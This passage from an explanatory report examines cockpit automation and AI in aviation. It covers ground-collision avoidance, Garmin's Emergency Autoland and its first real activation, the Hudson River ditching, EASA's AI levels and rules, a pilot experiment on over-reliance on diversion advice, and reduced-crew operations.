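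These counts are better evidence than most claims about accidents that pilots have prevented, because the system records a predicted impact and acts only when almost no time is left to avoid it. A few of the pilots might still have pulled up on their own. AFRL's statement that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes is an estimate of its potential, which a dozen rescues can't confirm.

### Landing without a pilot

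In some emergencies, nobody on board can fly the aircraft. In 1999, a Learjet lost cabin pressure and its pilots stopped answering the radio. It flew for nearly four more hours before crashing in South Dakota, killing all six people on board, including the golfer Payne Stewart. According to The Air Current, an aviation news service, the accident inspired the avionics company Garmin to develop Emergency Autoland for small aircraft and business jets.

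The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* describes three ways the system can start:

- A pilot or passenger presses a button.
- The system detects erratic flying, steadies the aircraft and checks whether the pilot responds. It takes over if there is no response.
- The aircraft loses cabin pressure and descends automatically to where people can breathe more easily. The system then checks for a response and takes over if there is none.

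Once active, Garmin's Autoland chooses an airport by comparing weather, wind and runway length, and broadcasts its plans by radio. It flies a route that avoids high ground and severe weather, lands, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines. A pilot can cancel it by pressing the autopilot button once, according to AviationPros' *Garmin Revolutionizes the Aviation Industry with the First Autoland System*.

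The system doesn't look out for other aircraft, follow controllers' instructions or check whether a runway is closed. If it loses GPS, it flies straight ahead and won't land until the signal returns. The Air Current adds that the system can't abandon a bad approach and try again.

Garmin and the regulators accepted less reliability than they would require of an airliner's automatic landing system, because they assumed that the pilots were already incapacitated. Such a system can be an excellent last resort but a poor substitute for a pilot who is able to fly. As a hypothetical example, if the system failed on one landing in 100 and everyone would otherwise die, it would save 99 flights out of 100. But if two healthy pilots would fail on only one landing in 10,000, leaving the system in control would make the landing 100 times more likely to fail.

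### The first real emergency

On 20 December 2025, a King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. Emergency Autoland took over and landed the aircraft safely near Denver. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) reports that the system broadcast "pilot incapacitation" over the radio.

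The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said this was wrong. According to its chief executive, the pilots put on their oxygen masks immediately and stayed conscious. He said they decided to leave the system engaged because they were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and did not know why the cabin had lost pressure, and that they monitored the landing and were ready to take over.

AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)* quotes the FAA as saying that the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control and that the agency was investigating. The NTSB said only that it was collecting information to decide whether the event met its criteria for an investigation. Neither statement addressed whether the pilots were incapacitated.

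Radio evidence supports part of the operator's account. Another pilot told AIN that he had heard someone on the emergency frequency, apparently speaking through an oxygen mask, report a loss of pressure. According to The Air Current, a recording captured one of the King Air's pilots explaining that they could only talk on that frequency. At least one pilot was therefore conscious for part of the flight, but the transmissions don't show that the crew deliberately left the system on. By the FAA's description, the system should have checked for a response before it took over, so two conscious pilots must have left that check unanswered. The operator's statement doesn't explain why.

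If the operator is right, the pilots used the system in a way its designers hadn't planned for. The flight manual limits its use to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation, although a captain may break almost any rule in an emergency. The pilots could take back control of the whole flight or none of it, so they couldn't change radio frequency without cancelling the landing. The manual also didn't warn them that the system can't go around.

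The flight shows that the system can complete a landing in a real emergency, but it is weak evidence that the system saved anyone, because two pilots with oxygen might well have landed safely by hand. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports that, as of October 2026, this was the only recorded activation outside tests. One success in one attempt is almost no evidence of reliability, since a system that failed 19 times out of 20 would still have a 5% chance of succeeding in a single attempt. Garmin's test flights provide stronger evidence.

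### US Airways 1549

People who doubt that machines can replace pilots often cite US Airways Flight 1549. On 15 January 2009, the Airbus A320 hit a flock of geese shortly after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York and lost almost all thrust from both engines. Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed it on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes later, and all 155 people on board survived.

Greg Feith, a former NTSB investigator, argued at a 2025 aerospace conference that a machine would have failed. According to Aerospace America, he said an autonomous system "would have tried to return to a piece of pavement" because it could not understand that a river might be the best place to land.

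This is true of Emergency Autoland, which considers only airports with a published satellite-guided approach. It is less clear for autonomous systems in general. Engineers could include rivers as possible landing sites, and a computer can calculate how far an aircraft will glide faster than a pilot can. It would be harder for the computer to judge whether a stretch of water was clear of boats and bridges, and whether the engines might recover.

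The NTSB had pilots try returning to a runway in a simulator, and they reached one in 8 of 15 attempts when they turned back immediately. In another attempt, the pilot waited 35 seconds, to reflect the time a real crew would need to understand the situation, and did not reach the runway. A machine that recognised the failure at once might have avoided that delay, but a roughly even chance of crashing in a city was a worse option than landing on the river. The NTSB concluded that Sullenberger's choice gave the people on board the best chance of surviving.

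His judgement also helped when he started the auxiliary power unit, a small generator in the tail, before the checklist called for it. This secured the electrical supply and helped keep the flight controls in normal law, which provides full protection against a stall.

He needed that protection because the aircraft was flying more slowly than he intended during the final descent, and close to the water he pulled the stick all the way back. The software kept the wing below its stalling angle. But part of the software was designed to damp slow pitching movements, and it weakened his last nose-up commands, so he could not use all the lift the wing had left. The aircraft hit the water at a descent rate of about 12.5 feet a second, more than three times the rate assumed in its ditching certification, and the rear fuselage broke open. The NTSB attributed the hard landing mainly to the low speed.

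Feith's example therefore supports a narrower claim than the one he makes. A pilot chose a landing site, which no automatic system on board could have done, and an automatic system then stopped him from stalling on the way there. The accident doesn't show what a system designed to choose a site would have done.

### Drones that land themselves

Military drones offer a rough way to compare automatic landings with manual ones. For years, US Air Force pilots on the ground landed Predator drones by hand, using a camera in the nose. The US Army's Gray Eagle, a close relative of the Predator, takes off and lands automatically.

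The accident rates of the two aircraft would come closest to comparing full automation with human control on similar airframes. But a remote pilot has a narrow view, feels none of the aircraft's movements and may have to cope with a delay in the radio link. If the Gray Eagle had fewer landing accidents, this would show that a computer lands better than a person working under those handicaps, but it would be much weaker evidence that a computer lands better than a pilot on board. The two services also train their crews differently and fly different missions, and both can accept losses that no airline could.

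### What the successful systems have in common

Auto GCAS, TCAS and Emergency Autoland differ from the systems that failed in accidents mostly in the quality of their inputs, how clearly the situation called for action, and how easily the crew could stop the system. All three do one narrow job in situations where pilots have very little time or can't act, but the systems that failed often had narrow jobs and little time too. MCAS, which pushed down the nose of the 737 MAX, had one of the narrowest jobs.

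| Function | Reliable inputs? | Clear trigger? | Could the crew cancel it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS | Usually: GPS and a terrain map | Yes: a predicted impact | Yes |
| TCAS flown by the autopilot | Usually: replies from the other aircraft | Yes: a predicted near-collision | Yes |
| Emergency Autoland | Usually: GPS and weather data | Mostly, though it activated on the King Air with conscious pilots | Yes, with one button |
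| MCAS before its redesign | No: one sensor | No: it could not tell a false angle from a real one | For five seconds, or fully by cutting power to the trim motor |
| Stall protection on Qantas 72 | No: it accepted false spikes | No, for the same reason | Not in time |
| Autothrottle on Turkish 1951 | No: one faulty altimeter | No: it reacted to a false height | Yes, but the crew didn't realise they needed to |
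| Autothrottle on Asiana 214 | Yes | No: the crew did not notice the mode change | Yes, but they noticed too late |

False inputs were the most common weakness in these failures. Fewer involved a system that the crew had no way to cancel, but being able to cancel it helped only when the crew knew something was wrong and had time to act. Handing control back to the pilots when the inputs fail does not fully solve the problem either, as the crash of Air France 447 showed.

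Giving a system authority over the pilots is also much easier to justify when its mistakes move the aircraft away from danger. If Auto GCAS activates by mistake, the aircraft usually just climbs for a few seconds. A mistaken order from TCAS normally makes the aircraft lose some height or deviate from its clearance. MCAS, by contrast, pushed the nose down shortly after take-off, when a false activation could kill everyone on board.

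## Advisory and autonomous roles for AI in the cockpit

MCAS, Auto GCAS and the other systems in the cases so far follow rules that engineers wrote. An AI system, as EASA uses the term, infers from its inputs how to produce a prediction, a recommendation or a decision. Many AI systems use machine learning, in which software derives a way to turn inputs into outputs from a large number of examples. A developer can therefore build a system that picks out other aircraft in a camera image without describing what an aircraft looks like. The drawback is that nobody can trace each output back to a rule that a person wrote.

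An AI system in the cockpit can be advisory, where nothing happens until a pilot acts, or autonomous, where it decides and acts itself, with or without a pilot who can stop it. Which role is better depends mostly on how much time the task allows and whether a pilot can independently check the system's answer.

### EASA's levels

In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) sorts AI into four levels by how the system and its user share the work. Level 0 AI analyses information in the background, without interacting directly with a user or contributing to a decision. The other three levels range from assistance to advanced automation.

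EASA published the latest version of its AI concept paper, Proposed Issue 03, on 3 June 2026. A concept paper sets out guidance the agency is considering and is not binding. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blogger's summary of the paper's opening chapters, describes two sub-levels for each of the upper levels. The cockpit examples here are illustrations, not EASA classifications.

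| Level | Who decides | Cockpit example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A, augmentation | The pilot; the AI sharpens what the pilot perceives | A camera system that points out nearby aircraft |
| 1B, assistance | The pilot; the AI helps choose | A ranked list of airports for a diversion |
| 2A, cooperation | The AI, in pursuit of the pilot's goal; the pilot can override it | Steering along a taxi route that the pilot has accepted |
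| 2B, collaboration or "human-AI teaming" | Both, with a shared goal and a shared picture of the situation | A virtual co-pilot that takes over some tasks when the pilot is busy |
| 3A, advanced automation | The AI; a person can step in when it sends an alert | A cargo aircraft with a supervisor on the ground |
| 3B, advanced automation | The AI alone | The same aircraft without a supervisor |

The scale of authority has four steps. At Level 1 the AI advises, and at Level 2 it mostly acts unless someone vetoes it. At Level 3 it acts on its own, although under 3A somebody may still be able to stop it. mefby considers the move from Level 2 to Level 3 the most important because the AI is then in charge.

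The accident record suggests that the move from Level 1 to Level 2 deserves at least as much attention. At Level 2 the pilots are formally in control, but the action goes ahead if they notice nothing, as it did when the autothrottle closed the throttles on Turkish 1951. EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask developers whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. Boeing's assumption that pilots would correct an MCAS fault within three seconds would probably have been judged unrealistic.

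### The European rules

EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They respond to the EU's AI Act, a general law that came into force in August 2024 and requires human oversight of high-risk AI. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and gives guidance on AI assurance, human factors and ethics.

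Public comments on the proposal closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that on 10 September, EASA's rulemaking system still listed it as awaiting responses to those comments.

This first proposal is generic. A second will write its requirements into the rules for particular parts of aviation, and *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that EASA planned to issue it in 2026. EASA may amend regulations including those on aircrew, air traffic controllers' licences and aerodromes, so the second proposal will presumably specify what training airline pilots need to work with an AI system. In the meantime, EASA has been applying its concept papers to individual certification projects through "special conditions", which are extra requirements for a product whose technology the existing rules don't cover.

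Rules for Level 3 are further away. The June concept paper explores such systems, along with reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and symbolic AI (reasoning from an explicit store of knowledge). EASA (2026), which took comments on the paper until 12 August, says that Level 3 opens the way to operations in which the user is remote or absent. *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (Weitering, 2024) reports that EASA's 2023 roadmap expected fully autonomous airliners around 2050. Certification was always the hard part of that forecast, even though AI has advanced quickly since then.

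### The FAA's approach

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in August 2024, gives no dates for the adoption of AI, unlike EASA's roadmap. In a briefing on its guiding principles, the FAA (2024) says it wants to use as much existing regulation as possible and avoid personifying AI. In line with the second principle, the agency makes the system's designer and the AI developer, "not the AI itself", responsible for meeting safety requirements, in a passage quoted in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*.

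The FAA also distinguishes learned AI from learning AI. A learned system finishes training before it enters service and stays the same until the developer issues an update. A learning system keeps adapting while in use, which the FAA warns may degrade its performance and weaken the developer's original safety case.

This distinction matters to pilots as well as to regulators. Aircraft running the same version of a learned system should normally respond alike to the same inputs, so a fault reported by one crew is a warning to every other crew, and a simulator can reproduce it for training. Systems that keep learning in service could come to behave differently on two aircraft, and a pilot's experience of one would then be a poor guide to the other.

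One weakness of a learned system is that the whole fleet makes the same mistake until somebody corrects it. In-service data can reveal such mistakes quickly, but the developer must show that each update is safe. The FAA acknowledges, in passages quoted by Unmanned Airspace, that this requirement limits how often the system can be updated.

The FAA has not settled how to show that a learned system is safe. On its *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning, the agency states that traditional design assurance can't do this alone. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report in the US transport department's repository, reviews the available verification methods and still finds uncertainty about how to certify these systems with confidence. The report appeared in June 2026, but its research ended in September 2024.

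### Prototypes and certification projects

Most of the cockpit AI that developers have publicly described is at the study or demonstration stage. The system closest to service seems to be one that detects other aircraft. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that Guillaume Soudain, EASA's AI programme manager, said an AI traffic-detection system might be certified early in 2026. In October 2024, Soudain had said that EASA's framework made it possible to certify a Level 1 system in 2025 (Dubois, 2024, *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*). EASA's September 2026 paper mentions no certified cockpit system and says developers are exploring AI assistance for aircrew.

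Other projects are at an earlier stage. At an EASA conference, Boeing presented its work investigating an AI system that taxis the aircraft, and the Lufthansa Group presented a troubleshooting assistant that uses a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Honeywell's DARWIN, a digital assistant meant to reduce workload, is a research project with European funding.

In September 2026, Kairós Aeroespacial showed a cockpit system called FOR-DEC AI in Cologne. EASA had picked it as one of ten finalists from 50 entries in a competition. The system organises information for the crew, compares options and points out uncertainties. Ryan quotes the company as saying that "the pilot remains the decision-maker". Conference attendees voted for the winners, so a medal would show that the idea was popular but would not establish that the system is safe.

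The name comes from a decision-making method that many airlines teach: facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution, check. The dash stands for a pause to reflect before deciding. A system that helps with the facts leaves most of the steps to the pilots, whereas one that recommends an option has already done four of the six.

### An experiment on diversions

Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, tested whether this difference affects what pilots decide. They recruited 32 professional pilots from four German airlines, 30 of them first officers, and put them in a desktop simulator of an Airbus A320 with a tablet beside it. The tablet listed nearby airports with their runways, weather, flying time and the fuel that would remain on arrival. Eight pilots used each of four versions:

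- **Baseline.** The tablet showed the table of airports with no AI support.
- **Recommendations.** After an emergency began, the system ranked the airports and recommended up to three.
- **Continuous support.** The system never recommended an airport. It highlighted possible problems, such as a wet runway, during normal flight and adjusted the highlights when an emergency began.
- **Both.** Pilots had the highlights during normal flight and the recommendations in an emergency.

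Every pilot handled an engine failure after leaving Geneva, a passenger's heart attack over the Atlantic, and the closure of Hamburg airport about an hour before landing there. The trap in the third scenario was the system's top recommendation, Hanover. It was the usual alternative to Hamburg, but it was filling up because every other flight bound for Hamburg also needed somewhere to land, and the system did not account for traffic. The researchers had told the pilots that the AI's recommendations were based only on what the table showed, and had encouraged them to think about other factors.

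The researchers counted pilots as over-relying on the system if they chose Hanover without considering traffic. Among those who chose another airport, some cited traffic and others simply preferred Berlin.

| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Rejected Hanover because of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
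| Both | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

The gap between one pilot and six is large, and it was the only statistically significant difference from the baseline (*p* = 0.02, in a test that looked only for an increase). The result is fragile, because if one of the six had chosen differently, the same test would give about 0.06, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers estimated that recommendations made the error six times as likely, but their 95% confidence interval runs from 0.92 to 39, which narrowly includes 1, or no effect.

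The effect looks smaller in the right-hand column. Two of the baseline pilots avoided Hanover without spotting the traffic problem, for reasons such as Berlin being closer. The difference in how many pilots thought of traffic is five against two, which could easily be chance in groups of eight. The recommendations may have done harm partly by drawing pilots' attention to Hanover, not only by stopping them from thinking.

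Highlights could also mislead pilots. The system marked slightly wet runways in red at several airports, including Berlin. Pilots without the highlights mostly commented briefly on the wet runways or not at all, while many who had them found the red hard to ignore, even though they considered the runways safe. An adviser can bias a decision through what it emphasises, even when it recommends nothing.

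Another limit is that the study's "AI" was a formula. It scored each airport by adding up marks for fuel, weather and so on, using weights the researchers had set by hand. They argue that pilots could understand its workings no better than a neural network's. That is reasonable for studying how people treat advice, but the experiment can't show what mistakes a real learned system would make.

In the 1990s, psychologists Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues had found similar behaviour with conventional automation in their work on automation bias. They distinguished errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine gave no alert, from errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong message despite evidence against it. In their 1998 simulator study, pilots tended to remember seeing cues that confirmed an automated message when no such cues had been present.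 Making pilots accountable for their performance did not significantly reduce their errors, although those who already felt accountable checked the automation more.

### The argument for keeping AI advisory

The case for giving AI only an advisory role in the cockpit usually rests on what pilots have done with conventional automation. It needs four premises:

1. Pilots catch errors that automation makes.
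2. AI will make errors of a kind that pilots can catch.
3. Receiving the advice leaves pilots able to catch them.
4. Pilots have enough time to do so.

Pilots catch some errors, though nobody knows what share. Qantas 32 is the closest precedent for advisory AI, but its five pilots had most of an hour to question the checklists.

The step from conventional automation to AI is hardest to justify where it assumes that pilots will be able to catch the AI's errors. When pilots caught a fault in the earlier cases, it was mostly because something else in the cockpit contradicted it. The Qantas 72 captain compared his flickering airspeed with the standby instruments, and the Lufthansa crew could feel the nose going down. A bad recommendation from an AI may not contradict anything else in the cockpit. Hanover had a suitable runway and acceptable weather, and every figure on the tablet was correct,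 but the problem was a fact that the tablet didn't show.

Some AI errors will be easy to see. If an AI taxi system lets the aircraft drift towards the grass, a pilot looking out of the window can stop it. So a pilot's ability to catch an error depends less on whether the software learned its task or followed rules than on whether the pilot has another source of information. Developers could test that ability before a system enters service by introducing known faults and counting how many crews notice.

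Other errors may be invisible on any single flight. Suppose a system recommends airports with slightly short runways a little too often. Each recommendation would look defensible, and only somebody comparing thousands of them would see the pattern. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of monitoring "systemic oversight" and distinguishes it from real-time oversight, in which a person corrects individual outputs. Pilots can provide only real-time oversight, so the developer or the airline has to provide the systemic kind.

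The diversion experiment counts against the premise that advice leaves pilots able to catch errors, though only weakly because it was small. The laboratory experiments that Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues combined also count against it. The boundary they found, where a system starts to select actions, falls between EASA's Levels 1A and 1B. Both levels are advisory, so a rule that AI must stay advisory would permit the kind of system most likely to weaken a pilot's independent judgement.

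To reduce over-reliance, the system can wait to show its choice until the pilots have made a first choice of their own. This has worked in other fields, although Zhang and colleagues note that users dislike it. One pilot in their study compared it to good practice between people, and preferred to let the other pilot speak first because a first officer will usually agree with a captain who has already named a favourite airport. Pilots might accept the delay for a diversion, but hardly during an engine fire.

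Pilots have to check advice in the same limited time they have to detect and diagnose the problem. In the engine-failure scenario, pilots with any of the three AI versions decided about 85 to 119 seconds sooner on average than those without, although the smallest of these gains was not quite statistically significant. In the more urgent medical scenario, recommendations alone did not clearly speed up decisions. Pilots who had already formed a plan with the help of the highlights were 82 seconds faster than those who saw only the recommendation, though this result was also borderline. The difference apparently arose because pilots who saw only the recommendation had to check it from scratch.

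On some tasks, pilots have no time to check the computer's advice. TCAS is formally advisory on most aircraft, but pilots must obey it at once, so they serve mainly as a slow link between the computer and the controls. Calling such a system advisory misleads people about who is making the decision. Gaube and colleagues warn of this "illusion of human control", in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

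The four premises hold best for slow decisions with plenty of independent information, such as most diversions. Even then, the third holds only if designers are careful about what they show and when.

### When a veto makes things worse

The argument for advice also assumes that pilots who reject it are usually right. This can be put as a calculation. Let *e* be the share of the system's recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong ones that pilots catch and correct, and *r* the share of right ones that pilots reject in favour of something harmful. If the system acts alone, the rate of bad outcomes is *e*. If pilots have the final decision, it is

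*e* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*) × *r*

The pilots improve matters only if *e* × *c* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *r*, meaning that they correct more errors than they introduce. With invented numbers:

| Recommendations that are wrong | Wrong ones caught | Right ones harmfully rejected | Bad outcomes per 10,000, system alone | Bad outcomes per 10,000, pilots decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 60% | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 50 |
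| 1 in 1,000 | 60% | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 14 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 60% | 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 5 |

The same pilots halve the bad outcomes in the first row but increase them in the second, only because the system is more reliable. In practice, outcomes in the second row might be even worse, because pilots who rarely see an error get out of the habit of looking for one.

The value of *r* differs greatly between tasks. A crew that rejects the best airport for a diversion will usually pick the second best and land safely, so *r* is tiny and the pilots' veto does little harm. When crews deviated from TCAS orders, the vertical distance between the aircraft generally shrank. Harmful rejections are much more likely there, so a veto has to catch many more errors to be worth having. Deciding whether pilots should have final authority over a particular task requires an estimate of *r* for that task, which incident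 reports almost never include.

### The argument for autonomy in bounded tasks

People who favour autonomy can also use the evidence on automation bias to support their case. If pilots will follow the advice anyway, asking for their consent adds a delay but not much of a check. On this view, it would be better to give the system authority over a narrow task, test it thoroughly on that task and let the pilots attend to something else.

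Automatic ground-collision avoidance and emergency landing systems show that letting automation take control of the aircraft can work. There would be a good case for giving the same authority to an AI system with equally reliable inputs and an equally clear trigger.

But those systems are conventional, so their record doesn't show that a learned system would do as well. Engineers can examine the rule that triggers Auto GCAS's pull-up. With a learned system they have to rely much more on testing, and testing for rare failures is slow. By the earlier rule of thumb, showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a million uses takes about three million representative uses without a failure. An update that changes the system's behaviour could put much of that evidence in doubt.

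According to mefby's summary, EASA accepts that nobody can verify every behaviour and instead limits the conditions in which the system may operate. The developer defines the conditions the AI can handle, called its operational design domain, and shows that the training data represent them. For a camera that finds the runway, these might be daylight, visibility above five kilometres and no snow. The limits help only if something reliably detects when the aircraft is outside them. A pilot could notice snow, but could hardly know that the training images lacked a particular pattern of glare.

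Designers can also limit what the system may do, regardless of what it calculates. For example, AI could interpret the camera image while conventional software limits how far the aircraft may turn in response. Such a limit doesn't require anyone to understand why the AI made a mistake. Boeing similarly limited MCAS's commands when it redesigned the system.

By this reasoning, taxiing is a better first candidate for autonomy than most tasks in flight. The aircraft moves slowly, the pilots can see where it is going, and the system can stop it if it cannot determine how to proceed. Stopping is not always safe, for example on a runway where another aircraft is about to land, but an aircraft in the air does not have that option.

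EASA is considering a rule that would make it easier to argue for autonomy. Certification has traditionally considered the harm a system does when it fails, but not the harm it prevents. Under the proposed "net safety benefit", according to mefby, the required assurance level could be one step lower for an AI system that demonstrably makes flying safer overall, though never where a failure would be catastrophic. The idea is sensible in principle, but it depends on knowing how many accidents the pilots would have prevented without the system, which the incident databases show is very hard to determine.

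### One engine failure in both roles

In the study's first scenario, an A320 leaves Geneva for London and one engine fails during the climb. The aircraft can fly on the other engine, but it should land soon. Geneva is close, but it has a crosswind and mountains around it. Paris Charles de Gaulle is further away and has long runways and excellent facilities. The system ranks Paris first, and 30 of the 32 pilots in the study chose it.

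In the advisory role, the pilots first secure the failed engine, which took several minutes in the study. They then look at the list, check the weather, talk to the airline and tell the controller where they want to go. At 300 knots, an extra two minutes of discussion moves the aircraft ten nautical miles, which matters little when it can stay in the air for an hour or more.

In an autonomous role with a veto, the system selects Paris at once, announces the choice and flies there unless the pilots stop it. The pilots save a little time and have more attention left for the engine. If Paris is the right choice, the result is nearly the same in both roles.

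Now suppose the cabin crew report a burning smell that no sensor has picked up. A possible fire makes it far more attractive to land at the nearest suitable runway, perhaps at Lyon or Geneva itself. In the advisory role, the pilots weigh this before they commit to an airport, whereas in the autonomous role they have to realise that the system has already committed to one. Paris lies almost on the straight line from Geneva to London, so the aircraft would barely turn, and pilots busy with checklists might not notice for some time that the system had chosen the wrong airport. Requiring them to acknowledge the choice would solve this, but the system would then be acting after consent and would lose most of its speed advantage.

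The case for autonomous action is stronger if both engines fail at low altitude. In the simulator tests after US Airways 1549, a delay of 35 seconds put the runway out of reach. A system that immediately turned towards the best landing site, while the pilots were still working out what had happened, might keep a site within reach that they would otherwise lose. The pilots could cancel the turn, but without engine power they couldn't regain the height it had used.

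An advisory system also needs a pilot who can act. If both pilots lose consciousness after the engine failure, the system will keep Paris at the top of its list, but the aircraft will not divert. A designer could cover this case by having an advisory system take control when nobody responds to it, much as Emergency Autoland does. However, such a system may take over while the pilots are conscious, as the operator says happened on the King Air flight from Aspen.

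## Replacing one of the two pilots with automation

If an airline pilot falls ill in flight, the pilot in the next seat can take over. Aircraft manufacturers have approached EASA about two ways of flying large airliners that would leave that seat empty for part or all of the flight.

In "extended minimum-crew operations", one pilot would be alone at the controls during the cruise while the other rested, and both would fly together the rest of the time. In "single-pilot operations", one pilot would be alone in the cockpit from take-off to landing. Under EASA's definitions, either arrangement must be at least as safe as flying with two pilots. New automation, a redesigned cockpit or help from the ground would have to make up for the second pilot's absence.

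As Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) explain in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, European rules currently require two pilots on commercial flights in any jet and in any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. The rules already allow "controlled rest", in which one pilot naps for up to 45 minutes while the other flies. The proposal to let one pilot fly alone during cruise would extend this to between two and two and a half hours, with the resting pilot away from the controls. It aims to reduce the number of pilots on long-haul flights, which often carry a third or fourth so that pilots can rest in turn.

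### What automation would have to take over

| What the second pilot does | What might replace it | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Checks the other pilot's entries, actions and decisions | Software that compares them with what it expects | A check on decisions that nobody could predict |
| Notices that the other pilot is ill, asleep or confused | Cameras, eye trackers, or a button the pilot must press at intervals | An instrument that detects every kind of incapacitation |
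| Takes over the flying | An autopilot that keeps the aircraft safe until somebody returns, or lands it | For single-pilot flights, an airliner that can finish any flight by itself |
| Shares the radio, checklists and calculations | Text messages from controllers, checklists that carry out their own steps | Proof that one person can cope with a complicated failure |

Cross-checking works because two people seldom make the same mistake. Suppose, hypothetically, that one pilot makes a dangerous mistake on one flight in 1,000 and the other catches nine in ten of these mistakes. A dangerous mistake then goes uncaught on one flight in 10,000. A lone pilot can check their own work, but will often still have the misunderstanding that caused the mistake.

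Two pilots can miss the same thing, as the crew of Asiana 214 did with the autothrottle. Software has a similar weakness if it uses the same data as the system it is checking. For example, a program relying on a frozen sensor would flag the pilot's correct action as an error. An AI assistant, such as the virtual co-pilot in EASA's AI levels, might also check some decisions. But if it suggests an airport and the pilot accepts, nobody has made a second, independent judgement.

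The second pilot also adds physical strength and attention. The crew of Ethiopian 302 needed the extra strength to raise the nose. On Lufthansa 1829, the extra attention allowed the crew to consult engineers while holding the stick back.

### The hazards of one pilot in cruise

The Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre led a study of both proposals for EASA, which published the results in June 2025. The researchers described how two pilots handle about 25 situations in cruise, from a radio call to a fuel leak or a hijacking, and worked out what would change if one pilot were resting. They used published research, interviews with industry, a survey of pilots and two simulator experiments.

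One hazard they could not resolve was that the lone pilot might become incapacitated without being noticed. In a 1971 experiment that simulated subtle incapacitation, the other pilot took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice, averaging 90 seconds. Rutten and colleagues argue that a monitoring system should do as well.

Train drivers have a vigilance device that they must respond to at intervals, and an airliner could have one too. If a pilot collapses at a random moment, the average delay before the next prompt is half the interval between prompts. To match an average delay of 90 seconds, the device would have to require a response every three minutes, or 50 times in a 150-minute shift. A cabin crew member who looked in every 15 minutes would take seven and a half minutes on average to find the collapsed pilot, and cargo flights have no cabin crew. Cameras that measure how far the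 eyelids have closed can detect drowsiness, but it is doubtful that they work reliably in all lighting and when the pilot wears sunglasses.

Drowsiness may be the more common problem. In one of the simulator experiments, 80% of the crews reported high fatigue when one pilot was at the controls, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep.

The resting pilot could not help immediately either, because people are groggy and think less clearly after waking. This state, called sleep inertia, can last up to 35 minutes. Even if a monitor raised the alarm within 90 seconds, the pilot it woke might not be fit to fly for another half an hour. If the cabin suddenly lost pressure at 35,000 feet, the resting pilot would have roughly 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness in which to wake up, understand the problem and put on a mask.

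The lone pilot would also have to stay strapped in for a shift that could last two and a half hours. Healthy pilots go a little over two hours between toilet breaks on average. A pilot who could not wait would leave the controls to a colleague who had just woken up.

EASA concluded that, with current cockpit designs and within the limits of the research, an equivalent level of safety for the cruise proposal "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". This is a weaker conclusion than finding that flying with one pilot is more dangerous. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of their planned systems for monitoring pilots and handing over control, so the researchers could not judge whether those systems would resolve the safety problems.

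### One pilot for the whole flight

Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, consider flights with no second pilot on board to wake. The aircraft would need to be able to complete or abandon a take-off, choose an airport and land without help. Emergency autoland already does some of this on small aircraft. But an airliner that could do all of it would leave its pilot with the awkward job of mostly watching, while occasionally having to make a sudden decision that the designers had not foreseen.

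Another possibility is a backup on board, such as a flight attendant with some pilot training. That person would have to stay in practice, and a cargo airline would have to add someone to the flight. An operator on the ground could instead watch several flights and help whichever had a problem. This would require a secure and reliable radio link, and the operator might be as bored as the pilot until an emergency began. Giving each flight its own ground pilot would not save a salary and would make communication harder.

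One pilot can already fly some small business jets, such as the Honda HA-420, provided the autopilot works. But regulators accept a lower level of safety for small aircraft, partly because an accident would kill fewer people, so these jets are limited evidence that one pilot could safely fly an airliner.

### EASA's change of timetable

EASA had become more cautious before it published the study. In January 2025, it postponed its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). After the study, it said it would focus its rulemaking on advanced cockpit technology for crews of two. It may reconsider reduced crews if a "smart cockpit", which would monitor the pilots and reduce their workload, is first shown to help in ordinary two-pilot flying.

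Dubois, in *EASA-Commissioned Report Renews Single-Pilot Operations Debate*, calls this a change of heart. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-pilot Operations Research* (2025) calls the conclusion "not unexpected", because EASA's safety plan had already said that cockpits would have to change. Both descriptions are fair, since EASA started the project in 2021 to explore single-pilot operations and had become less supportive of them by early 2025.

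### One pilot in the simulator

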